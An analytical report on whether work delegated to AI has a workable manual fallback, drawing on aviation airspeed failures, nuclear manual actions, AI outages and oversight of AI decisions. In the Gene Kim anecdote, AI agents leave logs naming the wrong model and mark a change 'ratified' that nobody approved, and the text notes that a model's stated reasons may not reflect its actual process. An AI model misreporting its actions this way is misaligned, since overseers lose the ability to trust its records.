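# Why cognitive work delegated to AI lacks a natural degraded mode

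## What a degraded mode is, and the argument that AI work has none

When a car's cruise control cuts out on a motorway, the driver controls the speed by foot instead. The speed varies a little and the driver tires sooner, but the journey continues. Engineers call it manual reversion when people take a task back from a machine and do it by hand. A lot of older automation allows this, and many organisations assume that artificial intelligence (AI) will too. They have begun to use AI systems to answer customers, screen payments, draft documents and write software, and they expect that if one fails, staff will do the work as they did before, only more slowly.

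One argument, however, is that much of the work delegated to AI has no such reduced form. AI has taken over judgment, whereas older machines took over routine adjustment. It leaves no set of steps for staff to follow, and it does more work than they could take on. On this view, a firm can have a substitute only if it builds one in advance. Assessing the argument takes care because "fallback" ordinarily covers several different things.

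### Degraded modes, fallbacks and safe stops

A degraded mode is a reduced but workable way to continue a task after part of the system that normally does it is lost. The work may be slower, rougher or less plentiful, as long as the people who depend on it still get enough.

A natural degraded mode exists when the earlier way of working is still available, so nobody has to design a substitute. Cars had accelerator pedals before they had cruise control, and every driver learns to use the pedal, so nobody had to plan for cruise control failing. A designed fallback is a degraded mode that someone builds and maintains, with people or machines, such as a hospital's emergency generator. Staff have no older way of powering an operating theatre to return to, so the hospital buys a generator, tests it and pays for its fuel.

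A natural degraded mode costs nothing to create, so it can also disappear without anyone deciding to end it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper on AI in British financial firms, describes a firm that replaces its fixed rules for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model. The firm has a natural degraded mode as long as the old rules engine is still installed and somebody can switch it back on. Once the IT department removes the engine, the firm has none. If the firm then pays a team to keep a set of rules current for emergencies, it has a designed fallback, which may contain the same rules.

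Shelby sorts a firm's AI systems by what would happen if the firm lost them. A system is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort, degradable if the service could revert to a manual process or a simpler program without more disruption than the firm has decided it can tolerate, and irreducible if nothing could take its place. "Degradable" is close to "has a degraded mode" as defined above, but it covers both inherited and purpose-built fallbacks. Grouping them is reasonable for a firm taking stock of what it has today, but they must be separated here because the question is whether AI work comes with a fallback that nobody had to build.

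A safe stop, unlike a degraded mode, ends the task in a harmless state. The emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant closes valves when pressure or temperature crosses a limit, and it can bring a unit to a safe state within seconds to tens of seconds, but the plant then produces nothing. An off switch for an AI system gives at most a safe stop, so a firm that can switch off its AI at any moment may still have no degraded mode. Some services lack even a safe stop. A bank that switches off the model screening its payments must either let payments through unscreened or hold them all, and both soon do damage. The subject also interests people who worry about dangerous AI, because switching off a system does more damage the more a society relies on it, and a workable degraded mode reduces that damage.

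A fallback exists in name only unless it has a known method, people able to carry it out, enough capacity and enough time. This test is original to this report.

- A known method is a procedure: steps that a trained person can follow to do the task without the machine, whether or not anyone has written them down.
- The people have to be on hand when the system fails, with the training, the permissions and the information that the steps require.
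- Capacity is a matter of throughput, the number of items of work that a team or machine completes in a given time. The fallback need not match the machine's throughput, because an organisation can shed load: it can drop or postpone some work so that the capacity left covers the rest. It does have to cover whatever cannot wait.
- Time is the interval between losing the system and suffering serious harm. The takeover has to fit inside it.

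Cruise control easily meets the conditions for a fallback. Drivers know how to use the pedal, the driver is already in the seat, one person can handle one car, and the car coasts for several seconds before it slows enough to trouble anyone behind. A fallback fails if it misses any one condition. Written plans often lack the people to carry them out, so Shelby does not count a fallback as a control if the firm has documented it but not provided the resources for it.

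### The argument and its logic

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Older fallbacks work because automation replaced a bounded control loop that had a known manual procedure.
2. AI replaces open-ended judgment.
3. AI leaves no procedure for people to go back to.
4. AI runs at volumes that people cannot absorb.

Therefore AI doing cognitive work has no natural degraded mode.

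A bounded control loop measures a few known quantities and adjusts a few known controls to hold a stated target. Cruise control, for example, measures speed and adjusts the throttle to hold the speed the driver chose. Open-ended judgment is work for which nobody has fixed the relevant inputs, the possible actions or the standard of success in advance. Someone who answers a customer's complaint has to decide which facts matter, what remedy to offer and what would count as a good answer, and two competent people may disagree on all three.

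The definitions depend on the kind of task, regardless of the technique the machine uses. In Japan, the engineering firm Yokogawa and the chemicals maker JSR let a reinforcement-learning system, a form of AI that learns by trial and error, control part of a chemical plant for 35 days. Although the system was AI, its task was a bounded control loop, so the argument doesn't rule out an operator taking back control of the valves.

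To pass the test, a fallback needs both a known method and enough capacity. Premise 3, that no procedure remains, denies the first condition, and premise 4, about volume, denies the second, so either premise would be sufficient without the other. If no procedure survives, an office has no fallback even if it handles only ten cases a day. Forty people with a flawless manual procedure still cannot handle ten million cases a day. Showing that a particular use of AI has a natural degraded mode therefore requires refuting both premises for that same use. It is not enough to find one office where the old procedure survives and another where the volume is small.

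Premise 2 supports premise 3, that no procedure remains, by claiming that judgment does not come in steps, so there are none to keep when AI takes it over. One could reject premise 2 and still accept premise 3, for instance because the firm threw away its manuals and dissolved the team. Premise 3 also does not strictly follow from premise 2. Loan officers, doctors and editors exercised judgment long before AI, mostly without a full set of written steps, and when one fell ill a colleague took over. So a task's need for judgment does not by itself rule out a human fallback. The argument needs a further claim, either that AI does the work in some way people cannot resume, or that organisations discard what a successor would need once AI is doing it. Much of the dispute is about that further claim.

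Premise 1 explains why cruise control and similar systems have natural degraded modes, and so answers the objection that manual reversion has always worked before. If premise 1 were wrong, the conclusion would still follow from the missing procedure or the excess volume, but it would be harder to see why AI should differ from earlier machines.

The conclusion also concerns only natural degraded modes. A hospital has no natural way of working without electricity, so it keeps a generator. A firm might likewise keep reserve staff, a simpler program or a second model in case its main AI system fails. The argument gives no reason to think that such a fallback must fail, and if anything it gives a reason to build one. The argument is also weaker when the volume of delegated work is lower. It hardly applies to a solicitor who has AI draft one letter a day and who wrote such letters for twenty years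 before.

### What skill decay has to do with it

The argument from procedure and volume would hold even if every worker kept every skill. It is easy to confuse with a better-known worry, skill decay, which is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Skill decay threatens a different condition, that people can carry out the method.

Suppose an insurer employs forty claims assessors who are as skilled as they were when the AI arrived, and each can settle thirty claims a day. If the AI settles 60,000 claims a day, the assessors can clear only 1,200 of them, or two per cent, and practice would not raise that figure by much. Or suppose the volume is modest, but an AI system has spent a year writing and rewriting the insurer's pricing software, and nobody on the staff ever learned how the parts fit together. Their skills have not declined, but they never included an understanding of this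 software. Training exercises are the usual remedy for skill decay, but exercises alone would not restore a fallback in either case. There is evidence that skills do fade, which makes matters worse for anyone relying on people, but the argument does not depend on it.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on process plants and flight decks. She observed that designers automate to remove the unreliable human operator, then leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. One of these is taking over when the automation fails, which requires skills that have faded from disuse and harder judgments than the routine ones the machine now makes. Her operators at least had something definite to take over, such as a temperature, a flow or an altitude. By 2026, people writing about AI safety had shifted the question from the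 operator to the institution. AI policies routinely promise human oversight and an off switch, but these writers ask whether a given hospital or plant could run for 72 hours without its AI, under stress, this week. By that standard, a real fallback has stated triggers, a person with the authority to shut the AI off, and a drill that managers have watched succeed. One thought experiment imagines a distillation column after three years of AI-assisted running. Its operators expect to steady it by hand in 15 to 30 minutes but need considerably longer. The example is invented and provides no data. It also remains close to Bainbridge's cases, because the column keeps its gauges, valves and written shutdown procedures when the AI is off. A complaint desk or a credit department has no such gauges, so it is unclear what people there would take over, even if they still had the skills.

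### Four ways of losing an AI system

How much an organisation needs from a fallback depends on how it loses the AI system. The system may stop responding, someone may withdraw it, its users may stop trusting it, or it may go wrong without anyone noticing.

Outages are the familiar case, and they have become common. Ookla runs Downdetector, a site where people report online service failures, and it analyzed American reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that the leading AI platforms had six major disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. On a major disruption day, reports exceed ten times the service's normal daily volume. Of the 51, Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39, Google's Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and OpenAI's ChatGPT for two.

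These figures count complaints, which also grow with the number of people who use a service and care whether it works, so they don't show an eightfold rise in failures. Claude was gaining users fast. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* describes one outage that Anthropic attributed to a surge in usage, during which the connections companies build into their own software mostly kept working. An outage like that can produce many Downdetector reports while a firm's automated work continues. Reports can also suggest a larger failure than the company confirms. On 3 September 2026, when several rival services were down, Downdetector recorded a spike for Gemini too, but according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, Google acknowledged only a partial problem with newly created access keys.

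Anthropic reported that its programming interface, through which other companies' software uses Claude, was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) translates this into roughly 20 hours of disruption and calls it substandard for business use. That averages under 15 minutes a day over a period that covers most of Ookla's quarter, so the disruptions on many of Claude's 39 disruption days must have been brief, partial, or confined to the consumer product. The rise is probably real, but the typical outage was probably short. Notebookcheck (2026) also mentions several Claude models failing at once in late August, after Ookla's data ended in April.

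The usual fallback during a short outage is to wait. When an outage affected several AI providers, the University of Iowa advised people on campus to try again in a few moments and to use other tools for critical tasks. It had seen no direct impact on its users at that point. Waiting is the simplest form of load shedding, and it works well for tasks that can be late.

It works poorly when someone withdraws the system. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by abruptly disabling both models for all customers, though its other models stayed available. Access began to return nineteen days later, on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US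 lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Nothing had broken, so engineers could not shorten the interruption, and customers could not know how long it would last.

The publisher O'Reilly describes how the order affected Gene Kim, who writes books on running software reliably. Kim had used Fable 5 to build a system that indexed his screenshots, videos and recorded meetings. The system had about 50 code repositories and 50,000 lines of code, most of them written within two months, and several AI agents, programs that act on their own for long stretches, kept it running. Kim had heard that the model would be withdrawn in ten days and had planned to spend them having Fable write documentation that a weaker model could follow, but he got only about one day. His sessions switched mid-conversation to Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, which he already knew could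 not operate the tools Fable had built. He recovered in a few hours, after discovering that Fable had drafted most of the documentation but never filed it. Two new Opus sessions stabilised the system using only those drafts.

This is one man's story about a personal project, and nobody's livelihood depended on it. It is still useful because skill decay cannot explain what happened, since Kim's abilities had not faded in two months. He lacked a procedure, and once he had found most of one, the fallback worked, although another model carried it out.

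An AI system can also keep answering after its users have stopped trusting it. In February 2024 ChatGPT produced nonsense for some hours before OpenAI fixed it. A plant's security staff may suspect that an intruder has got into the software advising the operators, and disregard its advice until they know more. In such cases people decide to stop using the system, so it is clear when the fallback should begin. The fallback also involves more work than in an outage, because the system's earlier output has to be checked. If a firm learns in June that its contract-review model has been misreading a clause since March, staff have to recheck three months of contracts while new ones keep arriving. The longer the fault goes undetected, the more capacity they need.

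Sometimes nobody notices the failure. Shelby calls this silent degradation. The model keeps returning outputs on time and in the expected format, but they become steadily less correct because the cases it meets have changed or the supplier has altered the model. Shelby gives the example of a hypothetical lender that moves into a new group of customers. Its credit model scores every application on time and every availability indicator stays green, but the scores fit the new customers less and less well. A firm that measures disruption in hours of downtime would record none. Small instances of the same thing occurred on Kim's evening. Log entries carried Fable's name all day although Opus was doing the work, a change went into the main code marked "ratified" when nobody had ratified anything, and the status dashboard was green throughout.

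When a system fails in this way, nothing triggers the fallback, so a firm could have the method, people, capacity and time for it and use none of them. A driver feels the car slow down when the cruise control drops out, but a lender has to check whether its system has failed. Shelby recommends watching for shifts in the incoming cases, testing the model on examples with known answers, and deciding beforehand how much error counts as failure, but concedes that this is considerably harder when the firm can reach the model only through a supplier's interface. Open-ended judgment adds another difficulty, because nobody has set the standard of success in advance.

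## Why manual fallbacks work for control loops

According to Premise 1, older fallbacks worked because the bounded control loops that machines took over were simple. If so, we should be able to see how that simplicity helps when a person successfully takes over from a machine. It should also be hard to find a bounded loop that nobody can run by hand, but this second prediction holds up less well.

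### How a person takes over a loop

An airliner's autothrust, which sets the engine power, runs the same kind of loop as cruise control. It measures the airspeed, compares it with the speed the crew selected, adjusts the thrust to shrink the difference, and measures again. If the crew selected 270 knots and the reading is 262, the autothrust adds power, then eases it back as the readings rise to 265 and 268.

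A pilot can hold an airspeed of 270 knots with one hand on the thrust levers. The pilot watches one number and moves one control, so the job fits within a person's attention. The target is a number, so two pilots will agree on whether the speed is right. Feedback comes within seconds, so the pilot can tell that thrust is too low if the speed keeps falling, and doesn't have to know the right setting in advance.

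The feedback probably matters most, since it lets a person reach an exact result through imprecise adjustments, but it works poorly when delayed. For example, someone using a shower at the end of a long pipe turns up the heat, feels no change, turns it up further, and gets scalded half a minute later.

Handing over a loop also takes very little information. The pilot needs the current speed and the target, and can ignore every adjustment the autothrust has made since take-off. By contrast, when Gene Kim lost access to Fable 5, the replacement model needed an account of what two months of work had produced.

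### Flying an airliner without a speed reading

Taking over is harder when the crew lose the measurement as well as the automation. An airliner measures its speed through pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice or insects can block them. The Airbus A330 has three, so its computers can compare readings and reject an odd one, but three probes in the same cloud can ice up together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables both a system and its backup. Airbus tells pilots in its training slides, *Unreliable Speed Indication*, that all the indications may agree and still be wrong.

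Pilots can nevertheless hold a safe speed without seeing it, because physics ties speed to things they can still see. In steady, level flight the lift on the wings equals the aircraft's weight. France's air accident investigators set out the balance in the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) as:

m·g = K·Ps·Cl·M²

Here m is the aircraft's mass, g is gravity, K is a constant for the type of aircraft, Ps is the pressure of the surrounding air, and M is the Mach number, the speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. Cl, the lift coefficient, rises with the angle at which the wing meets the air, until the angle becomes too steep and the wing stalls, losing lift. Rearranging gives M = √(m·g / (K·Ps·Cl)). The crew know the weight and the altitude, which determine m and Ps. If they also hold the angle fixed, Cl is fixed too, and only one speed satisfies the equation.

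In level flight, the wing's angle of attack follows from the pitch attitude, which is how far the nose points above the horizon. Gyroscopes measure pitch independently of the pitot probes, so ice on the probes doesn't affect the pitch display. Thrust has to match the drag at the chosen speed, or the aircraft will climb, descend or change speed. An engineer can therefore work out beforehand which pitch and thrust produce a safe speed at each weight and altitude, and the pilot can hold that speed by setting both values.

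Airbus pilots memorise rough pitch and thrust values for the first moments after airspeed readings become unreliable. On the A330 and A340 these are 15 degrees nose-up with full take-off thrust just after take-off, 10 degrees once the crew have reduced to climb thrust, and 5 degrees with climb thrust above about 10,000 feet. The crew then level off and look for the fault, using a table of pitch and thrust values for each weight, altitude and flap setting (Barthe, 2007). The memorised values are meant for when the aircraft isn't already flying safely. A crew cruising level with sensible pitch and thrust have little reason to move the nose abruptly. OPSGROUP's *I feel the need for reliable speed* makes the same point.

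In principle, this fallback meets all four conditions. The method is a short list of numbers. The people are two pilots already in their seats, with working pitch and thrust displays in front of them. They have enough capacity because they have only one aircraft to fly. There is also enough time. The BEA studied thirteen other cases in which A330s and A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise, and the longest continuous loss was three minutes and twenty seconds, so a crew has to fly this way only for minutes.

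The least mechanical step is recognising what has failed, which the crew must do before they use any of the numbers. Boeing's *Airspeed Unreliable* (1999), a checklist for the 767, lists possible signs, including blank or fluctuating displays, a difference between the captain's and first officer's readings, and simultaneous overspeed and stall warnings. The two warnings contradict each other, since the first means the aircraft is too fast and the second usually means it is too slow.

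### Time required and time available

Nuclear regulators have the most exact official version of the test. A modern reactor uses digital controls to start its safety equipment, with several channels in case one fails. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) that if those channels run identical software, a single hidden design defect can disable them all. For that case, a plant's owner may propose that operators start the equipment by hand. To "credit" a manual action means to count on it in the plant's safety analysis.

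An attachment to the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), chapter 18 of its review manual NUREG-0800, covers when NRC staff should accept such a proposal. The NRC wrote the original version for failures of digital controls and later widened it to manual actions in general. An owner may use another method but has to justify the difference. Mainly, the time available for the action must exceed the time it requires, and operators must be able to do it correctly and reliably within the time available.

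An analysis of the plant determines the time available, which is how long the action can wait after the failure before the safety analysis no longer holds. The time required comes from a written sequence of steps, each with its own estimate, and includes diagnosis, communication and walking. The sequence may use only the alarms, displays and controls that would still work during the event. If the job needs more people than the minimum shift, the estimate has to include the time to call them in.

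The figures below are invented to show the method. Suppose a digital fault stops a cooling pump from starting, and the plant can go 40 minutes without it.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Notice and acknowledge the alarm | 1 |
| Diagnose the fault and choose the procedure | 5 |
| Instruct an operator outside the control room | 2 |
| Walk to the pump | 6 |
| Open a valve and start the pump | 4 |
| Confirm the flow | 2 |
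| **Time required** | **20** |

The owner must add a margin for error to the estimated time required. One way the NRC accepts is to make the margin as long as the slowest recovery from any single plausible mistake. Suppose a task takes an estimated 20 minutes and 40 are available. If the worst mistake is walking to the wrong pump, and recovery takes 8 minutes, the total is 28 minutes, which passes. But the gap between the time required and the time available is only 20 minutes. When that gap is under 30 minutes, NRC staff look more closely and expect the owner to check the estimate by at least two methods, such as a walkthrough and a partial simulator.

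Then the plant's own crews do the job in real time on a full simulator. The average crew must be no slower than the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available. Say six crews take 16, 17, 19, 20, 21 and 24 minutes. The average is 19.5, within the estimate of 20, and the slowest crew's time plus the margin is 32 minutes, so the action passes. If only 30 minutes were available, the paper analysis would still pass because its total is 28 minutes. The simulator test would fail because of the slowest crew, even though that crew finished with six minutes to spare. The NRC requires the margin because it wants the fallback to work for any crew on shift, even when someone makes a mistake.

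Passing once isn't enough either. The owner has to monitor whether operators keep the skill, protect the procedure from accidental changes, and make sure that later alterations to the plant don't invalidate it. If no crew can do the job in time, the NRC advises the owner to consider automating it. Even for a task as bounded as starting a pump, the NRC expects the owner to prove that a person can do it.

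### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 crashed even though there was a known procedure for the failure its crew faced. On 1 June 2009 the A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with the captain resting and two co-pilots at the controls, when ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05. Eleven seconds later the co-pilot who was monitoring said they had lost the speeds. So the crew knew what had failed, but Lacagnina notes in *Sustained Stall* that they did not run the checklist for it.

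The pilot flying raised the nose beyond 10 degrees, about twice the memorised value for that height, and the aircraft climbed. By 2:10:46 at the latest, the main speed readings on both pilots' sides were valid again, after being wrong for well under a minute. At 2:10:51, at about 37,500 feet, the stall warning sounded. The aircraft stalled and stayed stalled until it hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board. When the BEA's investigators simulated the flight without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled slowly to the left but its pitch and altitude changed little.

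The crew had a method and enough time to use it, but they were not adequately prepared. Airbus's standard course for A330 pilots included an exercise on unreliable airspeed, but it simulated a failure at 900 feet, just after take-off. Neither co-pilot had practised the procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. Airbus and the airlines knew about the problem. Eighteen months before the crash, the editor of Airbus's *Safety First* had introduced Barthe's article on unreliable airspeed as a lesson already known.

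The crew also lost the quick, clear feedback that makes a control loop easy to take over. The stall warning stopped whenever all three measurements of the wing's angle to the airflow became invalid, even though the aircraft was still stalled, and started again when one of them became valid. The flight director, crossbars on the pilots' displays that show them how to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times, and for ten seconds it was set to a climb of 6,000 feet a minute. The unreliable-airspeed procedure has pilots switch the flight director off because its guidance can be wrong. Nobody can be sure whether the pilot flying followed that guidance.

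In the thirteen other cases, none of the crews carried out the procedure either, not even the memorised part, and four did not identify the failure as unreliable airspeed. Yet every aircraft stayed within its safe limits, and every crew got the autopilot back. Apart from five deliberate descents, altitude varied by no more than about a thousand feet. The pilots mostly held the nose steady or descended to gain a margin of safety.

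This weakens the idea that manual reversion succeeds because of a written procedure. The crews relied on ordinary flying, which was enough because the aircraft was already steady and the fault soon passed. The BEA could study only flights for which it had recordings and crew reports, so its sample includes only crews who landed safely. Not all crews handled such failures smoothly. On a TAM flight in 2003, which the BEA left out of the thirteen because it had no crew report, both pilots pulled the nose up, and there were several stall warnings and abrupt pitch-down inputs. That aircraft still stayed within 600 feet of its altitude.

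In a wider set of seventeen similar events, crews seldom used the procedure. Some told investigators that they found it hard to choose a procedure amid so many warnings. Others thought it did not apply because it was titled "unreliable airspeed" and they were certain their speeds were wrong rather than just unreliable. Holding five degrees of pitch is a bounded task, but recognizing when to do it takes some judgment. Premise 1 covers only the task the machine was doing, not the diagnosis that comes first.

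In 2023, a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus over the 2009 Paris-Rio crash, but an appeal court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026. The presiding judge criticised the lower court for ignoring the causal chain behind the pilots' actions (AFP, *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash*, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal. A criminal verdict can't settle a question about human performance, but the appeal judges treated the companies as responsible for maintaining the crew's ability to cope.

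### Loops that have no manual mode

Some bounded loops have no manual fallback. The clearest cases are fighters and experimental aircraft that designers make unstable on purpose, because an unstable aircraft manoeuvres more sharply and can fly with less drag. If the nose of a stable aircraft rises a little, the airflow tends to push it back down, but on an unstable aircraft the airflow pushes it further up, and the error grows faster and faster.

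Grumman built one such aircraft, the X-29, which first flew in 1984 and had forward-swept wings. Its computers adjusted the control surfaces up to 40 times a second. Keeping the nose steady is a textbook control loop, with a few measured quantities, a few controls and a definite target. But a person takes about a quarter of a second to react to something unexpected, by which time the computers could have made ten corrections, and no training would close that gap. The pilot steered by sending commands to the computers, and the designers added backup computers in case of failure because a person could not take over.

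Quick feedback therefore helps a person only if the process is also slow enough for them to respond in time, as it usually is with cars and airliners. An unstable aircraft moves too quickly for a pilot to control unaided, and it has no earlier manual mode to fall back on, because nobody could have flown it before the computers existed.

Telephone exchanges lost their manual mode in another way. In an early exchange, a caller gave an operator the number, and she plugged a cord into the right socket. The task was tightly bounded, and thousands of people knew how to do it. Automatic exchanges then made calls so cheap and easy that the traffic outgrew any possible staff. If an operator connects a call every 15 seconds, she handles 240 an hour, so an exchange with 100,000 calls in its busiest hour would need 417 operators, each with a place at a switchboard. Companies removed the switchboards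 long ago. People remembered the method for a while, but the capacity was gone. Similarly, when a British air traffic computer failed in August 2023, staff could process by hand only a fraction of the flight plans it normally handled.

The X-29 and the telephone exchange are both bounded, yet neither has a manual fallback, so boundedness alone (premise 1) can't explain why other systems have one. Some machines also lost their manual modes long before AI, so AI differs from earlier machines less sharply than the argument suggests. The exchanges do support premise 4, because volume alone removed their fallback.

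### Inherited and maintained fallbacks

Boundedness does explain why people can prepare a fallback in advance. The lift equation has so few terms that an engineer can fill in a table of pitch and thrust before any airspeed probe ices up. Starting a pump has a definite end point, so the NRC can ask for its steps to be timed and can tell whether a crew succeeded. Premise 1 is therefore right that bounded tasks are good candidates for manual reversion, but whether reversion works in practice depends on speed, volume and preparation.

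The argument contrasts AI with machines whose fallbacks supposedly existed without anyone having to prepare them. That is true of cruise control but only partly true of the airliner. In 1974 a Boeing 727 crashed because its crew had left the probe heating off and trusted the resulting readings. American investigators then recommended that pilots learn to rely on pitch when speed displays are unreliable. In April 1998 Air France's quick reference handbook still had no procedure for inconsistent airspeed, and the airline's manual did not include immediate actions for it until December 1999.

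Such a fallback can also fail through neglect. In February 1996 a Birgenair Boeing 757 crashed after something, probably insects, blocked a pitot probe. The crew never discussed the existing procedures for false speeds. Crews everywhere should have received urgent information after the accident, but many at several airlines still had not when an Aeroperu 757 crashed eight months later, after maintenance staff had left tape over its pressure sensors. After Air France 447, regulators changed the rules for airspeed sensors and pilot training also changed, according to AP's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*.

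The nuclear fallback is even less natural. Operators may have started pumps by hand before the digital controls arrived, but a credited action depends on a documented sequence, a simulator that matches the plant, licensed crews and continuing checks. Without that upkeep, the procedure could stop matching the plant after a few modifications, and operators might first discover this in an emergency, when a valve is no longer at the location listed in the instructions.

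Part of the manual fallback in flying is natural, because pilots learn to hold an aircraft level before they learn to use the autopilot. That skill carried the thirteen crews through. The rest is designed for times when leaving the nose alone would be dangerous, such as a failure just after take-off, close to the ground. The pilot then needs 15 degrees nose-up and full thrust at once, and can respond in time only because someone worked out those numbers beforehand and the crew was made to practise.

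## Whether AI replaces a different kind of work

Engineers could prepare for iced-up airspeed probes because they knew beforehand what a pilot would have to do. Premise 2, that AI replaces open-ended judgment, suggests that nobody can prepare in this way for the loss of an AI system, because the work changes from case to case. Some of the work firms now delegate to AI does vary this much, but a good deal doesn't. Whether a fallback survives also depends on how an organisation uses the AI, often more than on the kind of task.

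### How judgment differs from a control loop

An aircraft's autothrust needs an airspeed and a target, whereas an insurance claim for a flooded kitchen has no fixed set of inputs, possible actions or standard of success. The handler may need a plumber's invoice or a neighbour's account of when the pipe burst. They can think of a remedy that nobody listed, such as paying for a hotel while the kitchen dries out. They may learn of a mistake only months later, when the customer complains to a regulator.

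Open-endedness is a matter of degree, because a task can be open in one of these ways and closed in the others. Software that sorts hospital scans by urgency has one kind of input, an image, and one kind of action, moving the scan up or down a list. A programmer changing a piece of software has almost unlimited possible actions, but can run tests and learn within minutes whether the program still does what the tests check.

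Experts disagree about the standard of success, even when asked to apply one carefully. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, then compared work by AI models and human experts without knowing which was which. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that the graders agreed with one another only to a limited extent.

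The same review also contains evidence against premise 2. Margondai and colleagues conclude that AI has overtaken human experts fastest on bounded, well-specified tasks that someone can mark, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. This does not establish that AI mostly takes over bounded work, because benchmarks need answer keys and so favour tasks that have them. Firms can also delegate work that has none, such as complaint letters and contract reviews.

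### Skills, rules and knowledge

*Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, Jens Rasmussen's 1983 paper on how people control complex machinery, divides human performance into three levels. These levels give a rough scale for placing tasks.

Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious attention, as when a driver eases the pedal to hold a speed. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which may come from experience, a colleague or a manual. A pilot does this when setting five degrees nose-up after losing the speed reading, as does a clerk when returning an unsigned claim form. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no known rule fits. The person has to work out what the goal is, think of possible plans, and test them by trying them or by reasoning about how the system will respond.

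Moving up to the knowledge-based level is difficult. Rasmussen illustrates this with testimony from operators at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. One operator explained that he had interpreted a gauge through the emergency procedures, which covered only the accidents that the designers had anticipated. Another recalled the crew trying to decide which of several procedures applied, when none had been written for what was happening. The plant's machinery consisted largely of bounded control loops, but the failure required open-ended reasoning, much as the Air France crew had to diagnose a fault before any memorised number could help.

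Rasmussen's levels describe how a person does a task, so the same task can be at different levels for different people. A trainee may have to reason through the flooded-kitchen claim, while a colleague with twenty years' experience recognises the type of claim in a minute and knows what usually follows. This weakens premise 2 somewhat, because tasks that look open-ended to outsiders are often familiar to the people who do them every day, and these people may handle most cases by rule and reason through only a few.

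It also complicates the idea of a procedure. Rasmussen notes that people can report the rules they follow but can't describe how they perform at the skill level. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made a similar point two decades earlier in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), writing that "There are things that we know but cannot tell" and giving the example of a cyclist who cannot explain how he keeps his balance. Expert judgment probably works this way in part. An experienced claims handler may sense that something is wrong with a claim before she can say what.

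People can therefore state their steps reliably only at the middle level. At the skill level they can do the task but can't describe how, and at the knowledge level they have no steps until they work some out. People can still serve as a fallback without being able to state a method. A driver who takes over from cruise control, for example, can hold a steady speed but can't explain how. But this kind of fallback exists only in particular people, so a firm loses it when they leave, even if it keeps all its manuals.

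### Decisions that people cannot check

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* also contains an argument about judgment, separate from its better-known point about fading skills. The argument is about an operator whose job is to make sure a computer is making the right decisions.

If engineers can specify a decision completely, the computer will make it faster than the operator can, take more quantities into account and apply the criteria more precisely. The operator can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if the firm installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough for this decision, the operator is relying on the same judgment that the firm considered inadequate. When the operator and the computer disagree, nobody can tell which to believe. Bainbridge called monitoring the computer under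 these conditions "an impossible task".

A lender might adopt a credit model because its loan officers were bad at predicting who would repay. When the model rejects an applicant whom an officer would have accepted, the officer's disagreement is only weak evidence that the model is wrong. The lender could ask a second officer, but that officer comes from the same group that predicted poorly.

Bainbridge was writing about checking decisions. Extending her argument to fallbacks requires assuming that people who cannot check a decision also cannot make it, which doesn't follow. If the credit model fails, the loan officers can still decide on applications. They'll approve more bad loans, but a bank that can bear the losses for a few weeks has a degraded mode. The extended argument works only when human decisions would be too poor to tolerate.

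The argument also depends on why the firm bought the system. Allianz Partners, an insurance and assistance company, used AI agents to cut claims processing from days to minutes while people still made the decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*. A company that adopts AI for speed has no particular reason to think its staff's judgment was inadequate beforehand.

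People can sometimes check a result that they would not have found themselves. PYMNTS also reports that an AI system at the reinsurer Swiss Re produced over 1,000 fraud alerts in its first year and identified hundreds of chances to recover money that human adjusters had missed. An alert isn't proof of fraud, and PYMNTS doesn't say how many were false alarms. Once the system has flagged a suspicious claim, an adjuster can investigate it by ordinary means, but without the system, adjusters would presumably go back to missing such claims.

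Bainbridge's remedy was to have the computer make decisions using methods and criteria that a person can follow, at a speed they can keep up with, even if this makes it less efficient. Otherwise, a person who disagrees with a decision can't find the step they disagree with. A fixed set of rules for paying claims can meet that condition, but a large language model meets it poorly because people can't be sure that the reasons it gives for an answer are the ones that produced it.

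### An aid, a replacement, or new work

Organisations use AI in three ways that differ in what remains when the AI fails. They may use it to help with a process that people still run, to replace a process that people used to run, or to do work that nobody did before.

An aid normally keeps its degraded mode because people still do the work it assists. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) modelled for the US Food and Drug Administration how triage software changes the order in which radiologists read hospital scans. Without the software, radiologists read scans in order of arrival, except when a doctor interrupts with an emergency. With it, they read the scans it flags as suspicious before the others. A radiologist still reads every scan in both cases.

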